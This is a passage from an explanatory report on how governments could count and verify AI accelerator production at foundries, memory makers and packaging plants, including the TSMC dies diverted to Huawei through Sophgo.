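# Tracing AI accelerators through their supply chain: wafers, memory, packaging and assembly as points of verification

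## How an AI accelerator is made and why its production is counted

An AI accelerator is a processor package built for training and running AI models. It contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the logic and supply it with data quickly. Large AI developers run hundreds of thousands of accelerators in data centres. The number of accelerators a company or country has largely determines how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve.

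Governments have two reasons to want that number. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since 2022, and it needs to know whether the restriction works. Researchers have also proposed agreements under which states would limit their AI computing, and few states would sign one without a way to check that the others comply. Supply-chain tracing could serve both purposes. It means counting accelerators and their parts in the factories that make them, using records that the factories largely keep already, and following the counts from one production step to the next. It is attractive mainly because so few firms make accelerators and their parts.

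### From design to server rack

Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, is a convenient example to follow. Nvidia sells it with a processor named Vera in a platform called Vera Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia reported total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, so the platform still accounted for less than a fifth of it.

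Nvidia designs the chip but owns no plant that could make it. Its engineers use specialised design software. In a survey of market concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that three firms hold 74 percent of the market for that software. Nvidia's share of all AI accelerators is about 86 percent, according to analysts' estimates in the same survey. The design step produces only files, so an inspector has no chips to count yet.

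The files go to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung among its foundries in the *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report. TSMC makes the logic for Nvidia's leading accelerators. It prints the design in layers onto wafers, silicon discs usually 300 mm across, and then cuts each wafer into dies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest layers. Rubin uses a "3-nanometre" process, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology.

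TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. The research firm TrendForce put its share of the foundry business at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover every kind of chip a foundry makes, including cheap ones for power supplies and televisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates AI chip production, puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent for the advanced processes that accelerators need.

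Most of these advanced wafers do not become accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, together took about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other suppliers, which layer memory dies and connect them vertically into a single unit called a stack. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and Nvidia buys from all three. Akimitsu puts the market leader, SK hynix, at about 57 percent of HBM sales in 2025. Rubin uses the newer HBM4 generation, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2026 that all three suppliers had qualified and were producing it. *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* (김, 2026),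 a Korean newspaper report on Micron's results, includes his statement. It also puts Micron's share of the HBM market in the mid-teens and describes the company's plan to exceed 20 percent by the end of the year.

These shares are easy to confuse with shares of DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, where the order is different. Samsung led the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026 with 38 percent, ahead of SK hynix with 29, Micron with 21 and the Chinese maker CXMT with 9, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT's 9 percent is a share of all DRAM, so it does not directly measure how much HBM China can make.

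Memory has also become the most expensive part of the package. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the four big designers' component spending by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, carries 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 141 in the older H200. Supply is short enough that buyers order years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the increase.

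Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's main process for this is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of very short connections between them, and then mounts the assembly on a substrate, the base that links it to a circuit board. Ordinary packaging cannot fit so many connections into so small a space. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work, according to Akimitsu's figures for 2025. It has had to expand quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

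More firms are becoming involved in packaging and related steps. In November 2026 Nvidia announced a partnership with the Taiwanese company SPIL for advanced packaging, and it disclosed agreements with Amkor, which packages and tests chips, and KYEC, which tests them. Other suppliers, including Ibiden, Unimicron, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, provide the substrates.

Manufacturers test dies before cutting them from the wafer, so that they don't attach expensive memory to a defective logic die, and they test the finished package again. The share of units that work after a production step is that step's yield. Because yield is always below 100 percent, the number of accelerators produced can't be calculated from the number of wafers alone.

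Contract manufacturers then build the packages into boards, servers and whole racks. Nvidia names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the companies that assemble and test its final products. One Blackwell rack design connects 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, so a single delivery can hold a lot of computing power. Some racks go to the cloud company that will run them, while others go to server brands, system integrators and distributors, who resell them.

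These steps take months. In its model of 2025 production, Epoch AI assumes that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. It enters both figures as ranges. The memory must be on hand by the time packaging starts. If these lead times hold for Rubin, the accelerators that Nvidia shipped between late July and late October 2026 began as logic dies made between early April and early July, and were packaged between June and the end of August. October's counts of dies made and packages completed would therefore cover different chips.

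Economists commonly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Akimitsu gives scores of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging. Dividing 10,000 by each score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, about 2.4 for memory and 1.2 for packaging. Production is also geographically concentrated. Akimitsu puts 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, though that figure is based on a 2021 study and companies have since opened plants elsewhere.

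### Why a verifier would count at the factory

Any scheme of this kind has a declaring party, which states how many accelerators it has made, bought or sold, and a verifier, the state or body that checks the statement. In a treaty between two governments, each would declare its own chips and check the other's. Under an export control, the exporter declares what it ships and to whom, and the licensing authority checks the declaration.

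A large hidden stock of accelerators is the greatest threat to both an agreed limit and an export control. Suppose two states agree to hold no more than a million H100-equivalents each (a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 accelerators), and one of them keeps another 400,000 in an undeclared building. Inspectors could visit every declared data centre, find everything in order, and still miss a 40 percent breach. An export control can fail in much the same way, because refusing a licence has little effect if the buyer has already built up a large stock through other channels.

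Such a stock is difficult to find after the fact, because the chips spread out as soon as they are sold. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, and revenue from this group had almost tripled in a year. It is better to count the chips at the factory, because every Rubin has to pass through a handful of plants before it reaches any customer.

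Sales figures are a poor substitute for a factory count. Chip companies report revenue by business segment, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing that revenue by an estimated average price. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between year-end estimates from a trade website and a market-research firm. Google and Amazon design accelerators primarily for their own data centres, so many of those chips are never sold. Estimates with a margin of error are good enough for market research, but a government would want production records before accusing another of cheating.

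If the United States and China were to check each other's accelerators, much of the evidence about the American ones would be in the records of TSMC in Taiwan and of SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. This helps the verifier, because these companies are separate from the designer whose chips are being checked. But they are also outside both countries, so an agreement between the two governments would not by itself give access to their records. Checking Chinese accelerators would involve different firms, starting with designers such as Huawei and foundries such as SMIC, although the production steps come in the same order.

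### New chips and existing chips

Counting the accelerators that factories are making now requires different evidence from locating the ones they made earlier, though people often treat the two as a single question about "how many chips" a country has.

A verifier could count current production at the factories, using the number of wafers a foundry started, memory stacks a memory maker delivered, and packages that passed their final test. Such a count can be thorough from the day it begins, but it can include chips that left the factory earlier only if the firms have kept their old records and are willing to hand them over.

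To locate existing chips, a verifier needs invoices, customs declarations, serial numbers and visits to data centres. The verifier also needs to know who owns the buyer, because the American rules cover buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even when the buyer itself is in another country. A packaging plant has no reason to record who owns the companies that buy from its customers. As one example of a check on destination, a licence of February 2026 allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific customers in China, on the condition that every chip was first inspected in the United States.

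### Diversion and undeclared production

Cheating can take two forms. Diversion means moving recorded parts or chips to someone not entitled to them. Undeclared production means making parts or chips that never enter the records shown to the verifier.

If a party reports making 100,000 accelerators in a year, diversion and undeclared production would make its report wrong in different ways. In a case of diversion, it did make 100,000, but a reseller passed 5,000 of them to a forbidden buyer, so the production count is correct but the list of owners is wrong. In a case of undeclared production, its factories made 105,000. Every accelerator on the list may be in its listed location, and checking them one by one, even by the chip identifiers that manufacturers write into the silicon, would not reveal the extra 5,000 because they were never listed.

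A verifier can counter diversion with a good chain of custody, a documented record of who held an item at each step. To counter undeclared production, it needs independent evidence of how much the factories could have made, such as the quantity of memory or substrates that other companies delivered to them. Published estimates of chip smuggling deal with diversion, so a low estimate would be no evidence that undeclared production is rare.

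Each can contribute to the other. Someone who diverts memory stacks from a legitimate order has the scarcest component of an undeclared accelerator. The distinction also becomes less clear over time, because a chip that escaped the count when it was made is, a year later, part of an existing stock that has no honest record.

For the purpose of counting, the manufacturing sequence comes down to four stages. The firms in the table are those in Nvidia's supply chain.

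| Stage | What is counted | Who holds the record | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Wafers started and finished; working dies | The foundry, chiefly TSMC | Nvidia, which orders the wafers; the packaging firm, which receives the dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks made, tested and shipped | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Nvidia as the buyer; the packaging firm, which mounts the stacks |
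| Advanced packaging and testing | Packages assembled, passed and scrapped | TSMC and outside firms such as SPIL, Amkor and KYEC | Memory and substrate suppliers, from their deliveries; Nvidia |
| Server assembly, shipment and sale | Boards, servers and racks, with their buyers | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet and Nvidia; resellers for later sales | Customs authorities; the data-centre operators who take delivery |

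## Logic dies: wafer records and chip identifiers

Foundries keep detailed production records so they can trace faults in their own manufacturing. A wafer for an advanced accelerator goes through many hundreds of process steps over several months, and a fault in any one of them can spoil it. When dies fail their tests, engineers use the records to find out which machine handled those wafers, and when. A verifier could use the same records to work out how many dies the plant made.

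### What a foundry records

Every chip design needs its own set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns for the printing machines, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. A set is expensive and fits only one design, so a foundry's register of masks is close to a list of the chips it can make. Most printing machines can expose at most 858 mm² at a time. The largest accelerator dies take up nearly all of that area, which leaves no room on their masks for a second product.

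The foundry releases wafers into production in lots, usually of 25, that travel together in a sealed carrier. Each wafer has its own number near the edge, and its entry into production counts as a wafer start. The factory's software then logs the lot, machine, settings and time for every step, as well as any wafer that staff remove because it has cracked or failed an inspection. Every wafer started must later appear as finished, scrapped or still on the line.

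A tester then touches fine needles to the contacts of each finished die and checks its circuits. This produces a wafer map, a grid with a code for every die position. One code might mean that the die works fully, while others mean that it has a particular fault or works only in part. The wafer's yield can be calculated from the map.

The foundry's customer, a designer such as Nvidia, has some of these records too, including purchase orders, invoices, shipment notices and the design data used to make the masks. It usually has the wafer maps as well, because its engineers need them to improve the design and calculate the cost of each good die. It seldom sees the machine-by-machine logs, which contain the foundry's trade secrets. Because the customer has its own records, a foundry that understated its finished wafers would need the customer to alter them to match. Falsely reporting wafers as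 scrapped would be easier, since most of the evidence about scrap stays inside the plant.

How useful the second copy is depends on who is cheating. If Nvidia understated its purchases, TSMC's files would contradict it. Huawei and SMIC answer to the same government, which could tell both to report the same false number, so matching figures from them would be weaker evidence.

A foundry could also enter a lot under another product's name. The total number of wafer starts would then be correct, but the split between products would be wrong. To catch the substitution, a verifier would need the printing machines' logs, which record the masks used on each lot. Foundries are less willing to show these logs than any other records.

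### From wafers to working dies

Engineers estimate how many whole dies fit on a wafer with a simple formula, in which d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term of the formula divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's round edge. The logic die in Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 mm². On a 300 mm wafer, the first term comes to 86.8 and the second to 23.4, which leaves about 63 whole dies. The formula doesn't include the shape of the die or the gaps needed for sawing, so the real number can differ slightly. But every wafer of a given product has the same layout, so a verifier could establish it by looking at one.

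Yield is much harder to check. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 of these wafers, which have room for 630,000 dies. If it reports a yield one percentage point below the true figure, it can hide 6,300 working dies by counting them as scrap. The H100 uses one logic die, so that is enough for 6,300 accelerators, if someone can also obtain the memory and packaging. The discrepancy is less than one die per wafer, and yields normally vary by more than that from one wafer to the next. To hide 400,000 dies, enough for the secret stock in the earlier treaty example, a foundry that processed 100,000 wafers would have to understate its yield by a little over six percentage points.

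A verifier could check a declared yield against the yields of other products from the same production line. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without any defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the defect-free yield would be 44 percent for an 814 mm² die and 90 percent for a 100 mm² phone processor. Real yields can be close to these. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the defect-free yield of Nvidia's processors at 41.5 percent when they moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. Apple's much smaller A12 phone chip reached more than 90 percent at roughly the same defect rate.

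The method works less well on SMIC. Sources told CSIS that only about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B dies came off SMIC's line fully functional. For a die of 665.61 mm², the model then implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre and predicts a yield of about 79 percent for a 100 mm² phone processor. CSIS reports a yield of only 50 to 70 percent for SMIC's phone processors. In practice, defects tend to cluster, so more large dies work than the model predicts. Such a comparison might reveal a yield error of tens of percentage points, but it could not detect an error of one or even six points.

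Some dies with defects are also sold, which makes "yield" ambiguous. Designers include spare circuits in a large die and switch off the faulty ones by blowing small electrical fuses. The H100's die has 144 blocks of processing cores, and the main version of the product uses 132 of them. A die with a few broken blocks can therefore become an H100, and a worse one may become a cheaper product. The designer can also change the cutoff later, so dies stored as rejects may be worth packaging months later if demand rises.

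The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on SMIC's AI chips had risen to about 40 percent, but CSIS's industry sources insisted that it was still 20 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked with reduced performance. About 80 dies fit on a wafer, so the two figures correspond to 32 and 16 dies per wafer. Over 10,000 wafers the difference is 160,000 dies, and it could arise without anyone lying. Because a single percentage leaves too much room for interpretation, a verifier should ask for the wafer maps with their individual codes and the rule that decides which codes count as saleable.

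Fuses can also change which export rules apply to a die. According to CSIS, Nvidia created the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market, by blowing fuses on the A100 to slow the connections between chips. Both products started as the same die, so a foundry's count would give only their combined total, and the number of each would have to come from Nvidia's records.

### Serial numbers in the silicon

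A wafer map gives the position of every die, but the dies leave those positions when the wafer is cut. Manufacturers can still track each die by writing a serial number into it, called an electronic chip identifier (ECID). Naci Cankaya, who writes about the verification of AI agreements, describes the technique in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. An ECID typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer's number within the lot and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Someone who reads the ECID of a chip in a data centre could in principle look up which wafer it came from and its exact position on that wafer.

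The test equipment writes the ECID during wafer test, before packaging, by blowing fuses much like the ones that switch off faulty circuits. An inspector can later read the number without opening the package, by connecting a standard adapter to the chip's test port, a set of four or five pins accessible on the circuit board. This requires physical access to the board, and the manufacturer must have left the number readable through the port. Reading the chips in one rack of 72 accelerators this way would be tedious, and a large data centre has many such racks.

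An ECID is difficult to forge because a blown fuse cannot be restored. If a blown fuse stands for 1 and an intact one for 0, a forger could change 0101 to 0111 by blowing another fuse, but could not change it to 0011 without repairing one. This leaves the forger little choice over the altered identifier, and an error-checking code would expose most such changes. Rewriting the number freely would require opening the package and altering the circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Cankaya argues that laboratories could detect the repackaging, and probably also traces of the acids used to open the chip, but knows of no published work that demonstrates detecting tampering from acid traces.

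IEEE 1149.1, an engineering standard for chip test ports, has included the ECID since its 2013 edition. It gives manufacturers a common way to provide and read an identifier. It does not show that TSMC puts one in every accelerator die or has kept a list of those it wrote, so it establishes less than Cankaya's title claims. Cankaya infers both practices from how foundries work, and the body of the article is more cautious than the title, saying that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood".

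The inference is reasonable, because a foundry that wants to trace a failed chip back to a faulty machine needs an identifier on the chip and a record to match it with. But the list may not be complete or in one place. Outside firms do some of the testing for chip designers, and the company that tests the wafers may hold the identifiers, with the designer keeping another copy. TSMC may also have deleted older files. A government that wanted to rely on the archive would have to ask TSMC what it contains and how far back it goes.

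An archive could also be altered. Cankaya cites an August 2025 case in which Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. Cankaya reasons that insiders with such access might also tamper with production records. Photographing a screen is easier than changing a database without leaving a trace, so the case is only indirect evidence, but it still gives TSMC a reason to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, which would make later changes detectable.

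A complete list of ECIDs would be especially useful for spot checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for verifying rules on AI training in which inspectors examine a random sample of a party's chips and draw conclusions about the rest. The sample cannot cover unlisted chips, so Shavit adds supply-chain monitoring. Inspectors could check the party's declared list against a foundry's list of ECIDs.

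Neither list would help detect undeclared production at the foundry itself. Cankaya calls this possibility "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That is a good argument about chips from past years, but it is weaker for future production, because a government that expects a treaty to limit its accelerators has an obvious reason to start hiding some.

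### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

The best-known failure of foundry records involved dies that TSMC had recorded. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei was on an American trade blacklist, and TSMC said it had not supplied the company since September 2020. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

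TSMC suspended its shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei. The department also investigated TSMC, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more, since the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) still called the penalty "potential".

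The number of dies remains uncertain. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in the month of the discovery, reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo, its affiliate Bitmain and other Chinese design firms. It described this quantity as small compared with the tens of thousands of wafers that SMIC had processed for Huawei. The estimates then grew quickly. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million in April 2025, and SemiAnalysis later estimated more than 2.9 million.

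At about 80 dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take 25,000 wafers and 2.9 million would take about 36,000, even if every die worked. Either figure is hard to reconcile with "thousands" of wafers. Later official letters add little independent confirmation. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote of nearly three million chips. Elizabeth Warren, in a letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote of "potentially millions", citing press reports that include the Reuters article with Heim's estimate. The House committee valued the wafers at roughly $500 million in its 2026 letter, but it took that number from SemiAnalysis. The $1 billion in the Reuters report is twice that number, though this may only mean that one figure influenced the other.

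TSMC could probably settle the question quickly. It knows how many wafers it sent to Sophgo and what it charged for them, and it may well have test results for each wafer. Public estimates differ by almost a million dies because outsiders don't have those records.

Sources also disagree about which die TSMC made. CSIS identifies it as the logic die of the Ascend 910B, the model that TechInsights opened. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues instead that TSMC made the older die of the original Ascend 910, which it had already produced for Huawei in 2019 and 2020, and that the 910B and the newer 910C contain redesigned dies from SMIC. Later evidence favours CSIS on the main point. According to the House committee's 2025 letter, TechInsights found that TSMC had made critical components of the 910C too, and SemiAnalysis considers the dies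 usable in both models. The answer affects the die count, because a die of another size would change the number per wafer, and it affects how many accelerators Huawei could build from the dies.

An audit of TSMC's production would probably have found nothing wrong. The wafers had entered the line under an order number, TSMC had masks for them, and it had sent them to the company that placed the order. But the customer entry was false because, according to the House committee's 2026 letter, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee wrote that Chinese companies or their fronts could at that time simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user.

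ECIDs would not have prevented this, but they could have been used afterwards to link the dies inside Huawei's accelerators to particular shipments. Cankaya describes a stronger arrangement that Zhang and Guin proposed in 2019, in which every company in the supply chain signs a chip's ECID when it passes the chip on. The signatures for these dies would have stopped at Sophgo, and an inspector could have asked Sophgo to produce the dies.

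TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that the company's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who finally uses its chips and for what. It adds that this hinders TSMC from fully ensuring that nobody, including its own business partners, diverts them. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) noted that the statement came months after the discovery of the Huawei dies. The statement is accurate about the records described here, which follow a die only as far as the foundry's customer, although a company under investigation has a reason to stress how little it could have known.

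Heim told Reuters that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made such a chip for any company based in China, given the risk that it would reach Huawei. TSMC could see the design, since a foundry has the full layout of every chip it prints. If Tom's Hardware is right about the die, TSMC had made the same design for Huawei a few years earlier, and comparing it with the old masks might have revealed the match. The design files may have contained enough to raise suspicion, even though the records did not name the true customer.

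American rules now push foundries to look for such signs. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reported that foundries can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them. TSMC has also begun to ask customers for more information, including their locations, parent companies, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, according to Reuters sources cited in Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026). The checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries outside China. A front company can lie about its shareholders as easily as about its products. The name of its packaging firm is more useful, because that firm has its own record of the dies it received and can contradict the customer.

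## High-bandwidth memory: what its makers can record

The dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo could not work as accelerators until someone joined them to high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of the wafers used for this memory, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Their delivery records could therefore be used to estimate the maximum number of accelerators that anyone could build with their stacks. The records are less useful for finding out who has the memory now, because stacks sold to different customers are often identical.

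### How a stack is made

A stack consists of several thin memory dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. The memory maker prints the memory dies on 300 mm wafers, using masks designed for this product. It etches thousands of narrow vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal to connect the layers. It then tests the dies, grinds the wafers thin, cuts them up and bonds the working dies in a stack on the base die, usually 8 or 12 layers high.

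The maker tests the complete stack before shipping it. Micron describes its stacks of the older HBM2E generation as "known good stacked die".

Memory makers record wafers, lots and test results much as foundries do. A verifier could compare their counts of wafers, working memory dies, base dies and finished stacks. Every 12-layer stack uses 12 memory dies and one base die, so the counts should be simply related. Yield again complicates the comparison, because one bad layer usually spoils the whole stack. If each layer bonds successfully 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks (0.99¹²) will work.

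Suppose a maker processes 10,000 memory wafers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses a standard stack footprint of 11 by 11 mm. If each memory die fills that area, the formula for logic dies gives about 520 dies per wafer. Makers keep their yields secret, so the ones in this example are invented. If 80 percent of the dies work, the maker can attempt about 349,000 stacks of 12 layers. If bonding succeeds 99 percent of the time for each layer, about 310,000 stacks will survive. The maker could hide about 18,000 of these good stacks by reporting a success rate of 98.5 percent per layer instead. That is enough for almost 2,300 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which use eight stacks each.

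Base dies offer a partial check on SK hynix's count of its HBM4 stacks. Memory makers produced their own base dies through the HBM3E generation, but HBM4's base die contains more complex logic, and SK hynix has turned to TSMC to make it. Each stack needs exactly one base die, so TSMC's deliveries cap SK hynix's HBM4 output at a number that doesn't depend on SK hynix's own count. TSMC cannot tell how many stacks failed after it delivered the base dies, so a verifier would still need to see the scrapped stacks.

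The other two suppliers do not yet offer the same check. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry division, so one company holds both records. Micron makes its own base dies for HBM4 but plans to have TSMC make them for the next version, HBM4E.

### Converting stacks into accelerators

To estimate the number of accelerators from memory sales, a verifier needs to know how much memory each model uses. An HBM3E stack holds 24 GB with 8 layers or 36 GB with 12, according to Siemens (2026). In the table, the capacities for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 come from Epoch AI, and those for the other models come from their designers' published specifications. AI Frontiers gives the number of stacks in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

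| Accelerator | Memory | Stacks | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 5 × 16 GB | HBM3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 6 × 24 GB, with a little unused | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 × 24 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 × 36 GB | HBM3E |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 8 × 36 GB | HBM4 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 × 36 GB | HBM3E |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 8 × 24 GB | HBM3E |
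| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 × 16 GB | HBM2E |

A delivery of 24 million 24 GB stacks would be enough for 3 million B200s or 4 million H200s. To get an upper limit, the verifier has to assume that the buyer builds the model with the fewest stacks. The verifier can ignore packaging losses, because they only reduce the number of finished accelerators.

The limit applies only to designs the verifier knows about. A country short of memory could design an accelerator with four stacks instead of eight and make twice as many. Each would be slower at work that depends on moving data, but would still count towards a treaty limit. Some AI processors use no HBM at all. Nvidia planned a chip for China, the B30, with GDDR7 graphics memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A verifier would have to count such chips from their logic dies.

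Some HBM never goes into accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American accelerator designers used about 90 percent of the HBM sold in 2025 by value, up from 66 percent in 2024. The rest went to other accelerator designers and to products such as supercomputer processors and networking chips.

Outsiders usually have to start from dollars instead of stacks. Epoch AI calculates a designer's spending on memory from the number of accelerators, and its formula can be turned around:

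accelerators = HBM spending × packaging yield ÷ (GB per accelerator × price per GB)

Every term on the right except the memory per accelerator is an estimate. The suppliers don't consistently report their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole market by dividing one company's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. If an analyst puts that share at 50 percent when it is really 55, the market estimate will be 10 percent too large.

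### Why stacks are harder to trace than logic dies

A logic die belongs to one customer's design, and an expert who opens the package can recognise it, as TechInsights did with the die from TSMC. Most memory stacks, however, follow a public standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory. AMD, Nvidia, Google and Micron all contributed to the HBM4 version, according to James (2025). Nvidia and Google can both use 24 GB HBM3E stacks, so examining a stack would not usually reveal which of them ordered it. A company with spare stacks could sell them to another designer.

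This interchangeability has limits. HBM4 stacks take up more space than HBM3E stacks and have a 2,048-bit data connection instead of a 1,024-bit one. I-Connect007's *JEDEC Approaches Finalization of HBM4 Standard, Eyes Future Innovations* explains that one memory controller can support both HBM3 and HBM4, but that they need different interposers. A buyer can't put an HBM4 stack into a package designed for HBM3. Designers also spend months testing a supplier's stacks before accepting them. Anyone reselling stacks therefore has to find one of the few companies with a suitable design.

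Companies also routinely keep memory in stock. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory was for AI chips and that HBM made up about half of the raw materials for those chips. On those assumptions, Nvidia held roughly $1.4 billion of HBM, about an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates the whole world bought in the last quarter of 2025. If a verifier found that more stacks were delivered in a quarter than the accelerators built would account for, the extra stacks might simply be in storage, and the verifier would have to count the stored stacks to find out.

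High-bandwidth memory is much harder to resell after packaging. Patel (2024) explains in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* that nobody can replace or expand the memory in a finished package, and that a fault in the memory makes the whole package useless. Tracing therefore matters most from when the memory leaves its maker until it reaches the packaging line.

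### Serial numbers in memory

HBM stacks have electronic serial numbers. A 2015 edition of JEDEC's HBM standard requires every device to contain a register that identifies it. The register holds codes for the manufacturer and place of manufacture, the year and week of manufacture, and a 34-bit serial number, enough for about 17 billion values. The host system can read the register at any time without losing the data in memory. Patel, writing for the design-software company Cadence, confirms that every generation up to HBM3 has included the test port used to read the register, and that the port can still return a unique device number.

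Like foundries, the manufacturers have good reason to keep a list of these numbers for tracing faults, but they have not published how long they keep it or whether it includes the buyer of each stack. The standard makes the register read-only for the user but does not specify how the manufacturer must store the number, so it is unclear how difficult the number would be to forge.

An inspector would also need a way to read the register. The memory's test port is inside the package, so the accelerator's designer has to provide a connection or software for this. If Nvidia did so, an inspector could collect the numbers for all the stacks in a server and compare them with the manufacturers' lists.

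The production date might be useful even without those lists. If an inspector found a stack from March 2025 in a Huawei accelerator, the stack could not have come from the stock that Chinese companies built up before the American restrictions took effect. This assumes that newer generations have kept the date in the register and that nobody has altered it.

### The American control on loose stacks

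In December 2024 the United States imposed its first country-wide restriction on sales of HBM to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, introduced the restriction in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December.

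The control mainly targets Chinese accelerator designers such as Huawei, which had been buying most of their memory from Samsung. Like the rules on accelerators, it covers companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an exporter needs a licence, which the US government refuses by default. Samsung and SK hynix must follow the rule even when they ship from South Korea, because they make their memory with American equipment.

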